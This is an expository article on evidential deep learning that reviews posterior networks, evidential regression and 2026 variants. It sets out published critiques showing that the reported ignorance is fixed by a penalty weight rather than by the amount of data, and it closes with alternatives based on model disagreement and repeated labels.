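Training a network on examples of unfamiliar data has a limitation, because no collection of images can represent everything outside the training distribution. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) raise this objection in *Posterior Network* and add that the evidence a prior network produces, summed over all possible inputs, has no limit and may greatly exceed the number of training examples. When they trained a prior network on MNIST with random noise as its only unfamiliar data, its confidence increased as inputs moved away from the digits.

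Their posterior network ties evidence to the training data in three steps. An encoder first compresses each input to a point in a space with few dimensions. For each class, a second component called a normalizing flow then learns the probability density of that class's training examples in this space. The evidence for a class is its number of training examples multiplied by its density at the input's position:

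e = N × density, and α = e + 1.

If a class has 5,000 training images and a density of 0.004 at some point, an image at that point gets 20 units of evidence for the class. If two other classes have the same size and the same density there, the output is the (20, 20, 20) in the table. Far from all the training images, the densities approach zero and the Dirichlet becomes flat.

The network can be trained this way without unfamiliar examples because a probability density must integrate to 1. Each class therefore has a fixed total amount of evidence, equal to its number of training examples, and high density around those examples forces low density elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of an image that could be a 0 or a 6. It lies in a region with many training examples where the two classes meet, so it should have high risk and low ignorance. They report that their method detects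 unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods and is better calibrated when the test data drift away from the training data.

The budget applies to the compressed space, though, not the images, so an odd image gets little evidence only if the encoder maps it to an unusual part of that space.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

Many models predict quantities such as a distance or a price. In 2020 Alexander Amini and colleagues extended the evidential approach to such models under the name deep evidential regression. An ordinary model of this kind might output the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The evidential one outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. (This α is a single number and not a set of class parameters.) The three quantities of interest are then:

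- Prediction: γ
- Risk: β/(α − 1), the expected variance of the outcome around its mean
- Ignorance: β/(ν(α − 1)), the variance of the mean itself

Ignorance is the risk divided by ν. The same formula gives the variance of an average of ν measurements, so ν works like the number of observations behind the prediction.

Suppose a car estimates that an obstacle is 20 meters away, with α = 3 and β = 8. The risk is 4 square meters, or 2 meters as a standard deviation. If ν is 100, the ignorance is 0.04 square meters, or 0.2 meters as a standard deviation, so nearly all the uncertainty is scatter that more training would not remove. If ν is 0.5, the estimated distance and the risk are the same, but the ignorance is 8 square meters, or about 2.8 meters as a standard deviation.

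As in classification, one part of the loss rewards a good fit and another penalizes misplaced evidence. The second part multiplies the size of the error by 2ν + α. If α is 3, an error of 5 meters incurs a penalty of 1,015 when ν is 100 but only 20 when ν is 0.5, before the penalty is multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) lists several later versions, including one that predicts multiple quantities at once.

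### One model and one pass

All these methods need only one run of one network for each input, whereas an ensemble of five models requires training and running all five, and dropout requires many runs. The evidential outputs also have simple formulas for their means and variances, so computing them requires no sampling. This is an advantage for a system that must respond quickly or run on cheap hardware.

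Developers can also use K/S during training, because it is available at every step. *UASPL* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to self-paced learning, in which a network starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Such schemes usually count an example as easy if its loss is low, but some low-loss examples turn out to be hard later. UASPL uses K/S to adjust the penalty on wrong-class evidence, making it stronger for correct predictions with high ignorance and wrong predictions with low ignorance. Confident mistakes then count as harder, so the network trains on them later.

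The main argument for these methods is still that they detect unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence for this is now mixed. In tests on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Hofman and colleagues found that the original evidential method and posterior networks were among the worst performers.

### The 2026 version based on variational inference

Two groups have recently given the method a new theoretical basis. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a gap in the original penalty, which resets the evidence for the true class before measuring anything, so that evidence can grow without limit. A network can therefore learn to amplify its internal signals, and then even random noise may produce a lot of evidence.

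Their version, VI-EDL, treats the class probabilities as unknown, with a flat prior. The network's Dirichlet approximates the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would produce given the input. Variational inference, the standard technique for fitting such approximations, yields a loss that adds the same expected squared error as before to the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet, now with the true class included. Posterior networks already used a loss of this type, with a logarithmic error in place of the squared one.

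The change penalizes confidence even when the output is correct. A correct output of (27, 0, 0), which used to have no penalty, now has a penalty of 4.11 times a weight that the developer sets. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is about 2.1, while moving from no evidence to 27 units reduces the squared error by only 0.82. The network therefore gets a lower loss by stopping at a few units.

Tang and colleagues also replace the layer that produces the evidence. The new layer compares the direction of the network's internal signal with a learned direction for each class and ignores the signal's strength, which limits how large the evidence can get. They argue for adding exactly 1 to the evidence because their upper bound on the model's error on new data grows with the prior parameters and is smallest when each equals 1. That minimum falls at 1 partly because they rule out lower values.

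They compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, and BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells. The AUROC columns show how well each method detected house numbers among the photographs and abdominal CT scans among the blood cell images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | BloodMNIST accuracy | AUROC, CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 0.838 | 80.2% | 0.304 |
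| Ensemble of five | 91.1% | 0.873 | 90.2% | 0.513 |
| Original evidential method | 82.0% | 0.804 | 82.7% | 0.153 |
| VI-EDL | 92.3% | 0.936 | 89.7% | 0.775 |

The original method's 0.153 means it usually assigned more evidence to a CT scan than to a blood cell, although it had never seen a CT scan in training. Tang and colleagues suggest that staining and imaging artifacts produce unusually strong internal signals in medical images, which the old evidence layer converts into high evidence. The ordinary network did badly too, so the evidential loss can't be the whole explanation. Both changes seem to matter, since on the house numbers the full penalty alone gave an AUROC of 0.825 and the new layer alone 0.815, compared with 0.936 for the two together.

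### The 2026 version based on possibility theory

In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) think that probability is the wrong tool for describing ignorance. Probabilities must add up to 1, so even a flat distribution divides a fixed total among the options. In possibility theory, each option gets a value from 0 to 1, and only the highest has to equal 1. Total ignorance about a coin means every bias has possibility 1, so no bias is ruled out.

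Their method, DAPPr, rates every possible setting of a network's weights by how well it fits the training data, relative to the best setting. The possibility of a prediction is the rating of the best-fitting network that would make it. Nobody can search all those networks, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its output for one training image without changing its outputs for the others. Under that assumption, the possibility of a prediction for a training image is the probability it gives to the true label, so a prediction that gives the true label 30% has a possibility of 0.3.

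A second network learns to output a possibility function shaped like a Dirichlet. The loss lowers this function at the prediction whose possibility it overstates most. That point has an exact formula, (α − y)/(S − 1), so the loss takes about ten lines of code. An added penalty on the squared α's of the wrong classes limits false evidence, and ignorance is still measured as K/S.

On CIFAR-10, DAPPr classified 92.0% of the images correctly, compared with 83.6% for the original evidential method. It scored 91.7 at detecting house numbers, compared with 79.1 for the evidential method, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (where 100 is perfect). On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 2025 variant called F-EDL detected unfamiliar images slightly better than DAPPr. A plain ensemble was more accurate than DAPPr on both datasets. In the same comparison, the first prior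 networks classified only 24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a 2019 revision that swaps the two distributions inside the KL divergence classified 85% correctly.

Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on a set of multiple-choice science questions, and measured how well its ignorance score picked out questions from three other sets. The AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.95 for DAPPr, 0.74 to 0.78 for the original evidential method, and 0.53 to 0.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the three sets also contain school science questions, and the model could presumably answer many of them. A high AUROC here means that the ignorance score can detect a change of source, which is not quite the same as detecting questions the model can't answer.

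A more basic check is whether a model's ignorance falls when it is trained on more data. Ni and colleagues used both methods to train models on growing portions of CIFAR-100. DAPPr's ignorance fell steadily, while the original method's sometimes rose.

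## Whether labels alone can teach a model its own ignorance

A model's ignorance should shrink as it gets more data. An evidential network has to learn from labels how ignorant it is, but a label records only what happened, such as a coin landing heads or a digit being a six. It doesn't give the probability of that outcome, or how well anyone could have known that probability.

Suppose one coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips and another in 700 of 1,000. Starting from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), Bayesian updating gives Beta(8, 4) for the first coin and Beta(701, 301) for the second, which is about nine times narrower. Training a network to minimize its average loss does not teach it this difference. For both coins, 70% of the flips incur the loss for heads and 30% the loss for tails, so any given output has the same average loss on both, and the same output is best for both. This holds for any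 loss function that scores each flip separately and does not change with the number of flips.

The answer is less clear for an image classifier. It rarely receives the same image twice, so it estimates probabilities by pooling similar images, and the amount of data could still affect its reported ignorance through that pooling. Most of the theory leaves out pooling and covers either a single coin or a network flexible enough to fit every input separately.

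### Averaging before or after scoring

A loss for second-order outputs compares a whole distribution with one label. It can score the distribution's mean, or score every probability in the distribution and average the scores. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) sorts sixteen published methods by this choice. Ten score first, including nearly all the classifiers, while most methods that predict quantities average first.

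The table shows the log loss for each choice on a fair coin. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and it is measured in nats.

| Output | Average first, then score | Score first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Suppose a network outputs a distribution over the probability of a yes-or-no event. If training scores only the mean of that distribution, a flat distribution and a narrow one with the same mean get the same loss, so the labels can't teach the network which to report. If training scores each probability and then averages the scores, the flat distribution has a log loss of 1 nat, while certainty that the probability is 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so training penalizes the network for reporting uncertainty. This happens because the log loss and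 the Brier score are both convex, so their average over a spread of probabilities is never lower than their value at the mean. In the loss of Sensoy and colleagues, the extra penalty is the variance term.

### Collapse to a point

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for a loss. The network's uncertainty should fall, on average, as the sample grows, and its output should approach the true probability with unlimited data. A loss that scores each candidate probability before averaging, with no penalty added, fails the first requirement because it is always minimised by putting all the weight on the observed frequency, whatever the sample size. After a single flip that lands heads, for example, the network minimises the loss by being certain that the coin always lands heads.

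Developers prevent this by adding a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the flat distribution. The penalty resembles a Bayesian prior, but a prior counts only once, while the penalty applies at every training example, so its influence doesn't fade as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues argued that if λ is too large, the output never converges to the truth, and if λ is too small, the output collapses to a point as before.

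If training heavily penalizes narrow distributions, even a network with unlimited data on a coin may report a wide one. On a fair coin, a flat output raises the expected loss by only 0.31 nats over certainty about the true probability, compared with 0.80 nats on a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Narrowing the distribution much on the fair coin would reduce the loss too little to offset the penalty. A flat output would then mean "knowing the prediction does not matter", as Bengs and colleagues put it, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the network knows the coin's probability of heads.

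They also simulated a fair coin, using the Brier score, and measured the entropy of the best second-order distribution. On their scale, a flat distribution has an entropy of 9.97 bits and a single point has an entropy of 0.

| Penalty weight λ | 10 flips | 1,000 flips | 100,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

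The choice of λ matters a great deal, but in the lower three rows ignorance falls as flips accumulate, as it should. This happens because the figures depend on the number of flips divided by λ. For example, 100 flips with a weight of 1 and 1,000 flips with a weight of 10 both give 8.19 bits. The figures follow this pattern when the penalty counts once for the whole set of flips, like an ordinary prior. Evidential training applies the penalty at every example, so the rows would be level apart from chance variation in the share of heads.

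Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to judging each output by a single observation. A nearly flat distribution is a good report after ten coin flips and a poor one after ten thousand, but the loss doesn't take the number of flips as an input. A developer could lower λ as the data grow, but the developer would then be controlling the reported ignorance, rather than the model learning it from the labels.

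### The search for a better loss

These results concern particular losses, and a different loss might do better. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, which Hullman cites against second-order reports, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a second-order counterpart of a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster would expect the lowest loss from reporting exactly the second-order belief they hold. A strictly proper rule would give that honest report a lower expected loss than any other, and they conclude that no such second-order rule seems to exist.

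A forecaster who believes Beta(1, 1) and one who believes Beta(50, 50) both expect heads half the time, so they expect the same loss from any given report. If reporting Beta(50, 50) is best for the second forecaster, it is also best for the first, even though it misstates the first forecaster's belief.

The restriction to strictly proper rules is important. One of the paper's theorems states that, under certain conditions, no classification loss is even weakly proper, which requires only that honesty tie for best. This goes too far when there are two classes. The Brier score of the mean prediction meets the first set of conditions, and under it an honest report does at least as well as any other, though no better than a dishonest report with the same mean.

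Bengs and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the loss compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, when the distribution should be compared with a sample of probabilities. They write that such data "cannot exist even in principle", because each input has only one true probability. They infer that learning about ignorance has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which will affect how much ignorance the model reports.

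### Predicting quantities

Amini and colleagues presented the four-number output of *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) as "a grounded representation of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty", but the labels do not determine all four numbers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out that two of them, β and ν, affect the fit to the data only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

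In the earlier example of a car estimating the distance to an obstacle, suppose α is 3 and the combination equals 12. Here are three of the possible outputs, with variances in square meters.

| ν | β | Risk | Ignorance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.88 | 5.94 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 5.94 | 6 |

All three fit any set of measured distances equally well, yet the first attributes almost all the uncertainty to risk and the last almost all of it to ignorance. The penalty for misplaced evidence distinguishes between them, but it grows with ν, so the loss is lowest when ν goes to zero and the network attributes all the uncertainty to ignorance, whatever the data.

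The method had nevertheless given sensible results in practice, and Meinert and colleagues wanted to know why. They repeated one of the original tests with 50 networks, training each on 1,000 noisy points from the curve y = x³ with x between −4 and 4. As hoped, the networks' estimates of their own ignorance were high outside that range. But their estimates of risk peaked at a standard deviation of only about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere.

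This happens because, during training, the penalty drives ν down quickly where the network's early errors are large. Where the network soon fits well, the penalty weakens and ν stays higher. The reported ignorance therefore reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve. Meinert and colleagues conclude that its numerical value has no standard statistical meaning and that only comparisons between inputs are meaningful. They call the method a heuristic that has given decent results.

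Even the comparisons can mislead if some regions are noisier than others, because noise also produces large errors, and part of the risk is then counted as ignorance. In their tests, dividing each error by the width of the predicted distribution reduced this problem. They also suggest estimating the risk from that width, and their estimate was close to the true value of 3.

### A reference for the right amount of ignorance

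We can't say that a network reports the wrong amount of ignorance without some idea of the right amount. Jürgens and colleagues suggest drawing many new training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how much the predictions for a given input vary. They call the result the reference distribution. It depends on the network's design and training method, and they don't present it as the true amount of ignorance. It would also miss any error that all the retrained networks share. But it narrows as the training sets grow, which is the behavior missing in the coin argument.

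They then prove that evidential training does not generally reproduce this distribution. Without a penalty, averaging first leaves many outputs tied for best, both for classes and for quantities. Scoring first makes it optimal for a sufficiently flexible network to put all the probability on a single point. Adding the penalty removes both problems but sets what they call an "uncertainty budget". The value of λ fixes the total ignorance that the network can report across its training examples, and training only determines how that total is distributed among them.

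Their theorem about the penalized losses states only that, for any source of data, some value of λ and some input give a distribution that differs from the reference. This leaves open whether a well-chosen λ would work.

A simulation by Jürgens and colleagues partly addresses that gap. The task had one input feature, and the true probability of a positive label varied between 50% and 90% along it. They trained small networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and resampled each training set 100 times to estimate the reference. Without a penalty, the networks that scored first reported almost no ignorance. A penalty widened their distributions, but these still differed a lot from the reference, especially in the half of the input range with no training data. No value of λ they tried, from 0.001 to 0.5, brought the two close together.

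In a second test, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With the unpenalized loss that scores first, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the loss that averages first, the parameters varied widely between runs, as expected if many outputs tie for best. Adding a penalty reduced both the growth and the variation.

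### A target that does not depend on the amount of data

The most exact account of what these networks learn comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They show that several losses with quite different motivations, including those of posterior networks and of the 2019 revision of prior networks, all train the network to match a target Dirichlet. With the log loss and a penalty of weight λ, each label has the effect that 1/λ observations of its class would have in Bayesian updating. Over many labels for one input, the best output is

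Dirichlet(α₀ + η/λ),

where α₀ holds the prior parameters, normally all equal to 1, and η holds the true probabilities of the labels. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula.

Consider an input whose labels are positive 70% of the time.

| Penalty weight λ | Best output | Standard deviation | Ignorance, K/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.13 | 0.17 |
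| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.014 | 0.002 |

A model that sees 7 heads in 10 flips should report Beta(8, 4), and one that sees 700 heads in 1,000 should report Beta(701, 301). But the developer's choice of λ determines how much ignorance a network reports. With λ at 0.1, the network moves toward Beta(8, 4) even if it trains on a million flips, and with λ at 0.001, it moves toward Beta(701, 301) even if it trains on ten.

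For a single coin, setting λ to 1 divided by the number of flips makes the formula give exactly the Bayesian answer, but then the developer has supplied the count that the network was supposed to learn. With images, no single count would be right, because some kinds of image are common in the training data and others are rare. The Dirichlet parameters always sum to K + 1/λ, so an ideally trained network would report the same uncertainty, K/S, for a dog breed with 20 training photographs as for one with 20,000.

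The choice of λ also changes the reported risk, though risk is a property of the outcome and shouldn't depend on how a developer trains the model. With 70/30 labels, the true risk is 0.88 bits, but the best output implies 0.86 bits when λ is 0.1 and 0.79 bits when λ is 1.

The formula holds only for the log loss. The original evidential method uses squared error, and Shen and colleagues show that its target is also fixed, though it has no simple expression. Their version of the method's penalty includes the evidence for the true class, which Sensoy and colleagues remove. The original still has the same problem, because its loss also scores one label at a time, so the argument about 7 in 10 and 700 in 1,000 applies to it unchanged.

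Real networks don't reach the exact optimum, so Shen and colleagues checked the predictions on image data. They trained several methods on samples of increasing size and used mutual information to measure ignorance on held-out images. Accuracy rose with sample size, but ignorance stayed almost constant and never approached zero. In another test, changing λ changed the reported risk, as the formula implies. The methods they studied included posterior networks, which use the number of training examples in their architecture but not in the target of their loss.

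### The error in the 2022 proofs

Shen and colleagues also found a mistake in two of Bengs and colleagues' 2022 proofs. The proofs take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity, because differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous distributions) falls without limit as a distribution narrows. With the correct value, the penalty for collapsing to a point is infinite, so any λ above zero prevents the collapse, and the claim that a small λ leads to collapse is false.

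The correction strengthens the overall case against the method. The claim about large values of λ now applies to every value above zero, since the output never converges to the truth, however much data the network has. But the correction also changes the diagnosis, because the confidence of a network trained with a penalty settles at a finite level instead of growing without limit. The developer chose that level, perhaps unknowingly, and it may be too high or too low.

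### Why the method can still detect unfamiliar inputs

Evidential networks have often been good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which is puzzling if the ignorance they report is arbitrary. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing these networks with an existing detection method, which trains an ordinary classifier to give familiar inputs a low "energy" and unfamiliar inputs a high one. The energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores. An evidential network does nearly the same with the sum of its Dirichlet parameters, which training pushes toward about 1/λ on familiar inputs. If the developer also trains on unfamiliar examples, as with prior networks, the sum for those examples moves toward K, the number of classes.

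On this reading, a smaller λ should improve detection, because it widens the gap between the two sums. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller values always gave a higher average AUROC. A λ of 0.0001 works well for separating the two groups of images, even though it is absurd as a statement about evidence, since it implies that the network has seen 10,000 labels for every image.

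On this account, detection may also fail far from the training data. Unless training includes unfamiliar examples, the loss does not determine the output there, so low evidence depends on how the network happens to generalize. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the techniques meant to ensure low evidence did not clearly help. Results from training on unfamiliar images were sensitive to the choice of architecture, and the density models in posterior networks could perform poorly even when the compressed space had a moderate number of dimensions.

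### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of evidential learning can accept most of this and reply that users seldom need to know how ignorant a model actually is. A hospital that flags unusual scans for a radiologist only needs to know which scans have the highest ignorance scores. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. Jürgens and colleagues grant that many applications need only relative values, and think this probably explains why the method does well in them.

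The reply works well for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It is less convincing for comparisons among familiar inputs, such as the two breeds of dog, where the best output gives no ranking by K/S. It also doesn't cover decisions that depend on the size of the uncertainty, such as whether to pay for another flip of a coin before betting. For a fair coin, a network trained with λ at 0.1 would report Beta(6, 6), which implies that the flip is worth 0.077 of the stake, or four times the variance. With λ at 0.01, it would report Beta(51, 51), which implies a value of 0.0097. If a flip cost 0.05 of the stake, the decision to buy it would depend on λ rather than on how much was known about the coin.

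Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) defend the method as a useful heuristic, following Meinert and colleagues. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, they estimate how likely people are to click on search results. Their model multiplies the probability that a person looks at a position in the list by the probability that the item there is attractive, and it outputs a Beta distribution for each probability. Many pairs of values explain the same clicks, so a single estimate would hide much of the uncertainty. They prove that the best outputs under their own loss also collapse to points, so they use an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distributions wide. In their experiments, the distributions captured the model's ignorance about items it had not seen before. However, the strength of the penalty and the stopping time are further settings that partly determine the width.

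In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) replace the evidential loss with an ordinary loss on the mean of the Dirichlet, and prove that the difference between the two shrinks as evidence grows. An ordinary softmax classifier is then a special case. On a data set of spoken commands, networks trained with the simpler losses matched those trained with the original in accuracy and in choosing which answers to withhold. This result can support either side. It lets developers use standard training tools, but the simpler losses, like ordinary training, ignore the total evidence. If leaving the total evidence out of the loss hardly changes performance, including it probably wasn't teaching the network much about its ignorance, at least on this task.

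### Whether the 2026 versions escape

By 2026 some researchers considered the question settled. *Can we trust our models?* cites the critiques for the general conclusion that evidential deep learning is unsuitable for measuring ignorance properly. Other researchers have tried to give the method a sounder basis.

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive the loss that Shen and colleagues analyzed from a generalized form of Bayesian inference, in which a "temperature" τ sets how strongly each observation counts. The loss is the expected log loss plus 1/τ times the penalty, so λ equals 1/τ. The best output is again the prior plus τ times the label probabilities. They also show that when S is large, mutual information is close to (K − 1)/(2S) nats. Both usual measures of ignorance therefore depend on S, which τ fixes, so switching between them makes no difference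 here.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reported quantity does not go to zero with unlimited data, and they call it distributional uncertainty to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty about the network's weights. The new name avoids mislabeling the quantity, but users still cannot tell from it whether more data would help.

VI-EDL, Tang and colleagues' version, still applies its penalty to every example with a weight the developer sets, so its loss has a fixed target too. Its new layer's limit on evidence isn't a count of relevant examples either. Tang and colleagues say their derivation restores the method's Bayesian legitimacy, but their review of earlier work doesn't address the critiques. They report real improvements in detecting unfamiliar images, of the kind the energy comparison would lead us to expect from a better detector.

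DAPPr's reported ignorance fell steadily as the training set grew, but its theory does not explain why. Ni and colleagues average their loss over single labeled examples and give the added penalty a fixed weight, so 7 heads in 10 flips and 700 in 1,000 would again lead to the same best output. They also assume that a large network can fit each training image separately, which means that similar images do not influence the target. The decline must therefore come from how real networks generalize from one image to another. That could still be useful, and it is more than Shen and colleagues found in the older methods. But the loss does not guarantee that the decline will happen at the right rate or on other data.

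Shen and colleagues attribute all these difficulties to keeping only one network. Many networks that disagree about a given input can fit a small training set, and a larger set rules more of them out, so the amount of disagreement gives information about sample size that single labels lack. The disagreement also provides a second-order distribution that a network can be trained to match in place of labels, and the 2023 result against second-order scoring rules does not apply to that kind of training. Shen and colleagues trained one network to reproduce the spread of predictions from several others, which had been trained on random subsets of the data. This avoided the problems they had found in the older methods, but it required training all the other networks first.

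## The case for measuring ignorance from disagreement

If a network can't learn how ignorant it is from one label per input, a second-order report needs another source of information, such as disagreement. When models trained for the same task disagree, that suggests ignorance. People may also disagree about how to label the same input, which suggests risk because the input itself leaves the answer open. Subtracting the risk from the total uncertainty leaves the ignorance.

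### Several models

Suppose five models estimate the chance that a scan shows disease. For scan A they output 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and for scan B they all output 0.5. The mean estimate for both scans is 0.5, which gives a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For scan B, all of that uncertainty counts as risk. For scan A, the five outputs have an average entropy of 0.58 bits, which counts as risk, and the remaining 0.42 bits count as ignorance.

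How much the models disagree depends on how the developer made them differ. A Bayesian starts with a prior over candidate models and multiplies the weight of each by the probability it gave to the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, with each rate equally likely at first. After ten flips with five heads, the weight on 50% rises from 33% to 99%, and little disagreement is left. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large neural network. Bayesian neural networks approximate it by learning a distribution over the network's parameters and drawing several networks from it.

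A deep ensemble is a simpler method, in which the developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights. Training constrains the outputs more near the training data than elsewhere, so the networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Dropout instead produces varied outputs from repeated runs of one trained network.

Random starting weights don't help with a single coin, however. If it lands heads in 7 of 10 flips, every fully trained member outputs 70%, and the members agree as closely as they would after 700 heads in 1,000. The bootstrap avoids this by training each model on a different random sample of the data. If each model gets 8 of the 10 flips, their estimates have a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points if each gets 800 of the 1,000. The disagreement now reflects the amount of data, but it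 is still too small because the models' samples overlap so much. The standard error of an estimate from ten flips is 14.5 points, about twice the spread among the models.

### One network that imitates a hundred

Running many models on every input is slow. Shen and colleagues' bootstrap distillation runs them only during training. They trained 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training images. They then trained one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the 100 predictions for each image.

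They compared it with networks that learned from labels alone and with two older kinds of distillation, from an ensemble of 100 networks and from dropout. The table gives AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from four other sets of images, using mutual information as the ignorance score.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet objects | Distorted CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
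| Evidential, squared error | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Evidential, log loss | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap did only slightly better than the best evidential method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Shen and colleagues report that the distilled ensemble and the distilled bootstrap both did clearly better than the evidential methods. With the better of two ignorance scores, the distilled ensemble's AUROC averaged 0.81 across the four unfamiliar sets, while no evidential method trained on labels averaged more than 0.71.

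With the distilled bootstrap, unlike the evidential methods, reported ignorance also fell toward zero as the training set grew. Shen and colleagues have not proved that this must happen with neural networks. Training fewer than 100 classifiers saves money but weakens detection, especially on CIFAR-100, where performance kept improving as the number of classifiers rose from 5 to 100.

### Two labels for one input

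Repeated labels can reveal ignorance without a second model, as a second doctor's opinion did for the X-rays. Suppose a model can't tell coins that land heads 90% of the time from coins that land heads 10% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. With one flip per coin, this mixture looks the same as a set of fair coins. But two flips of a coin from the mixture match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. With 1,000 coins, chance would rarely move the share of matches by more than about 3 percentage points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

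The pairs also show how far the true probabilities lie from the mean. Both flips land heads with probability E[p²], which is 0.41 here. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.5² = 0.25, gives a variance of 0.16. The standard deviation is therefore 0.4, which is how far each coin's probability of heads is from 50%.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. Their model learns to predict two independent labels for each input, and it can use one label when predicting the other. They compare this to cheating in an exam, where a student who doesn't know the answer gains by looking at someone else's paper, but an expert doesn't. Once trained, the model needs no real second label. It computes the probability of an answer y, and then the probability of y given that someone else has already answered y. The variance of the true probability of y is

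p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)].

For the mixed coins this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, and for fair coins it is zero. The term in brackets measures how far seeing one flip would move the probability. Here the model learns that figure from data, without assuming anything about how mints make coins.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs of labels, its stated variances are also correct on average over the inputs it does not distinguish. A pair of labels is an ordinary outcome, so developers can train the model with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The impossibility results for second-order scoring rules concern losses computed from one label at a time.

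The variance also gives a confidence interval. For a calibrated model, at least 95% of inputs with an estimated variance of v have a true probability within √(v/0.05) of the model's estimate. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the margin is about 9 points. For the mixed coins, the interval runs from 0% to 100%. When there are only two possible outcomes, a developer can get valid intervals from a badly calibrated model by correcting its variances with a separate set of paired labels.

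### From pairs to a full distribution

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels per input. Their simplest method works on a classifier that someone has already trained:

1. Sort inputs into groups that get similar predictions from the classifier.
2. For a sample of inputs in each group, collect k independent labels per input.
3. Convert the labels for each input into proportions, such as 3 votes out of 5 for "cat".
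4. For a new input, find its group and report that group's whole collection of proportions.

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the distribution it reports matches the distribution of true probabilities in the group. Without assuming anything about the form of the data, they prove that the risk term in the entropy split then equals the group's average true risk, and that the ignorance term measures how far the true probabilities spread around their mean.

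With a finite number k of labels per input, the match is approximate, and the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels per input are too few to estimate entropy by averaging the entropy of each pair. For a toss-up, the two labels match half the time, which makes the input look certain, so the average comes out at 0.5 bits instead of 1. Two labels are enough, though, for another common measure of risk, 4p(1 − p), because it is twice the probability that the labels differ.

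Because the guarantee applies to groups, a user can learn from it that the model has grouped 90% coins with 10% coins, but not which kind a particular coin is. On this account, ignorance is the variation among inputs that the model treats alike, and a better model could reduce it by separating those inputs.

### Tests against human labels

Both teams tested their methods on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with at least 50 human labels each. The share of people who chose a label serves as that label's true probability. Ahdritz and colleagues used half the images to calibrate an ordinary classifier and the other half to measure the error in its estimated risk.

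| Method | Average error in estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 1 label per image | 0.501 |
| 2 labels | 0.307 |
| 5 labels | 0.158 |
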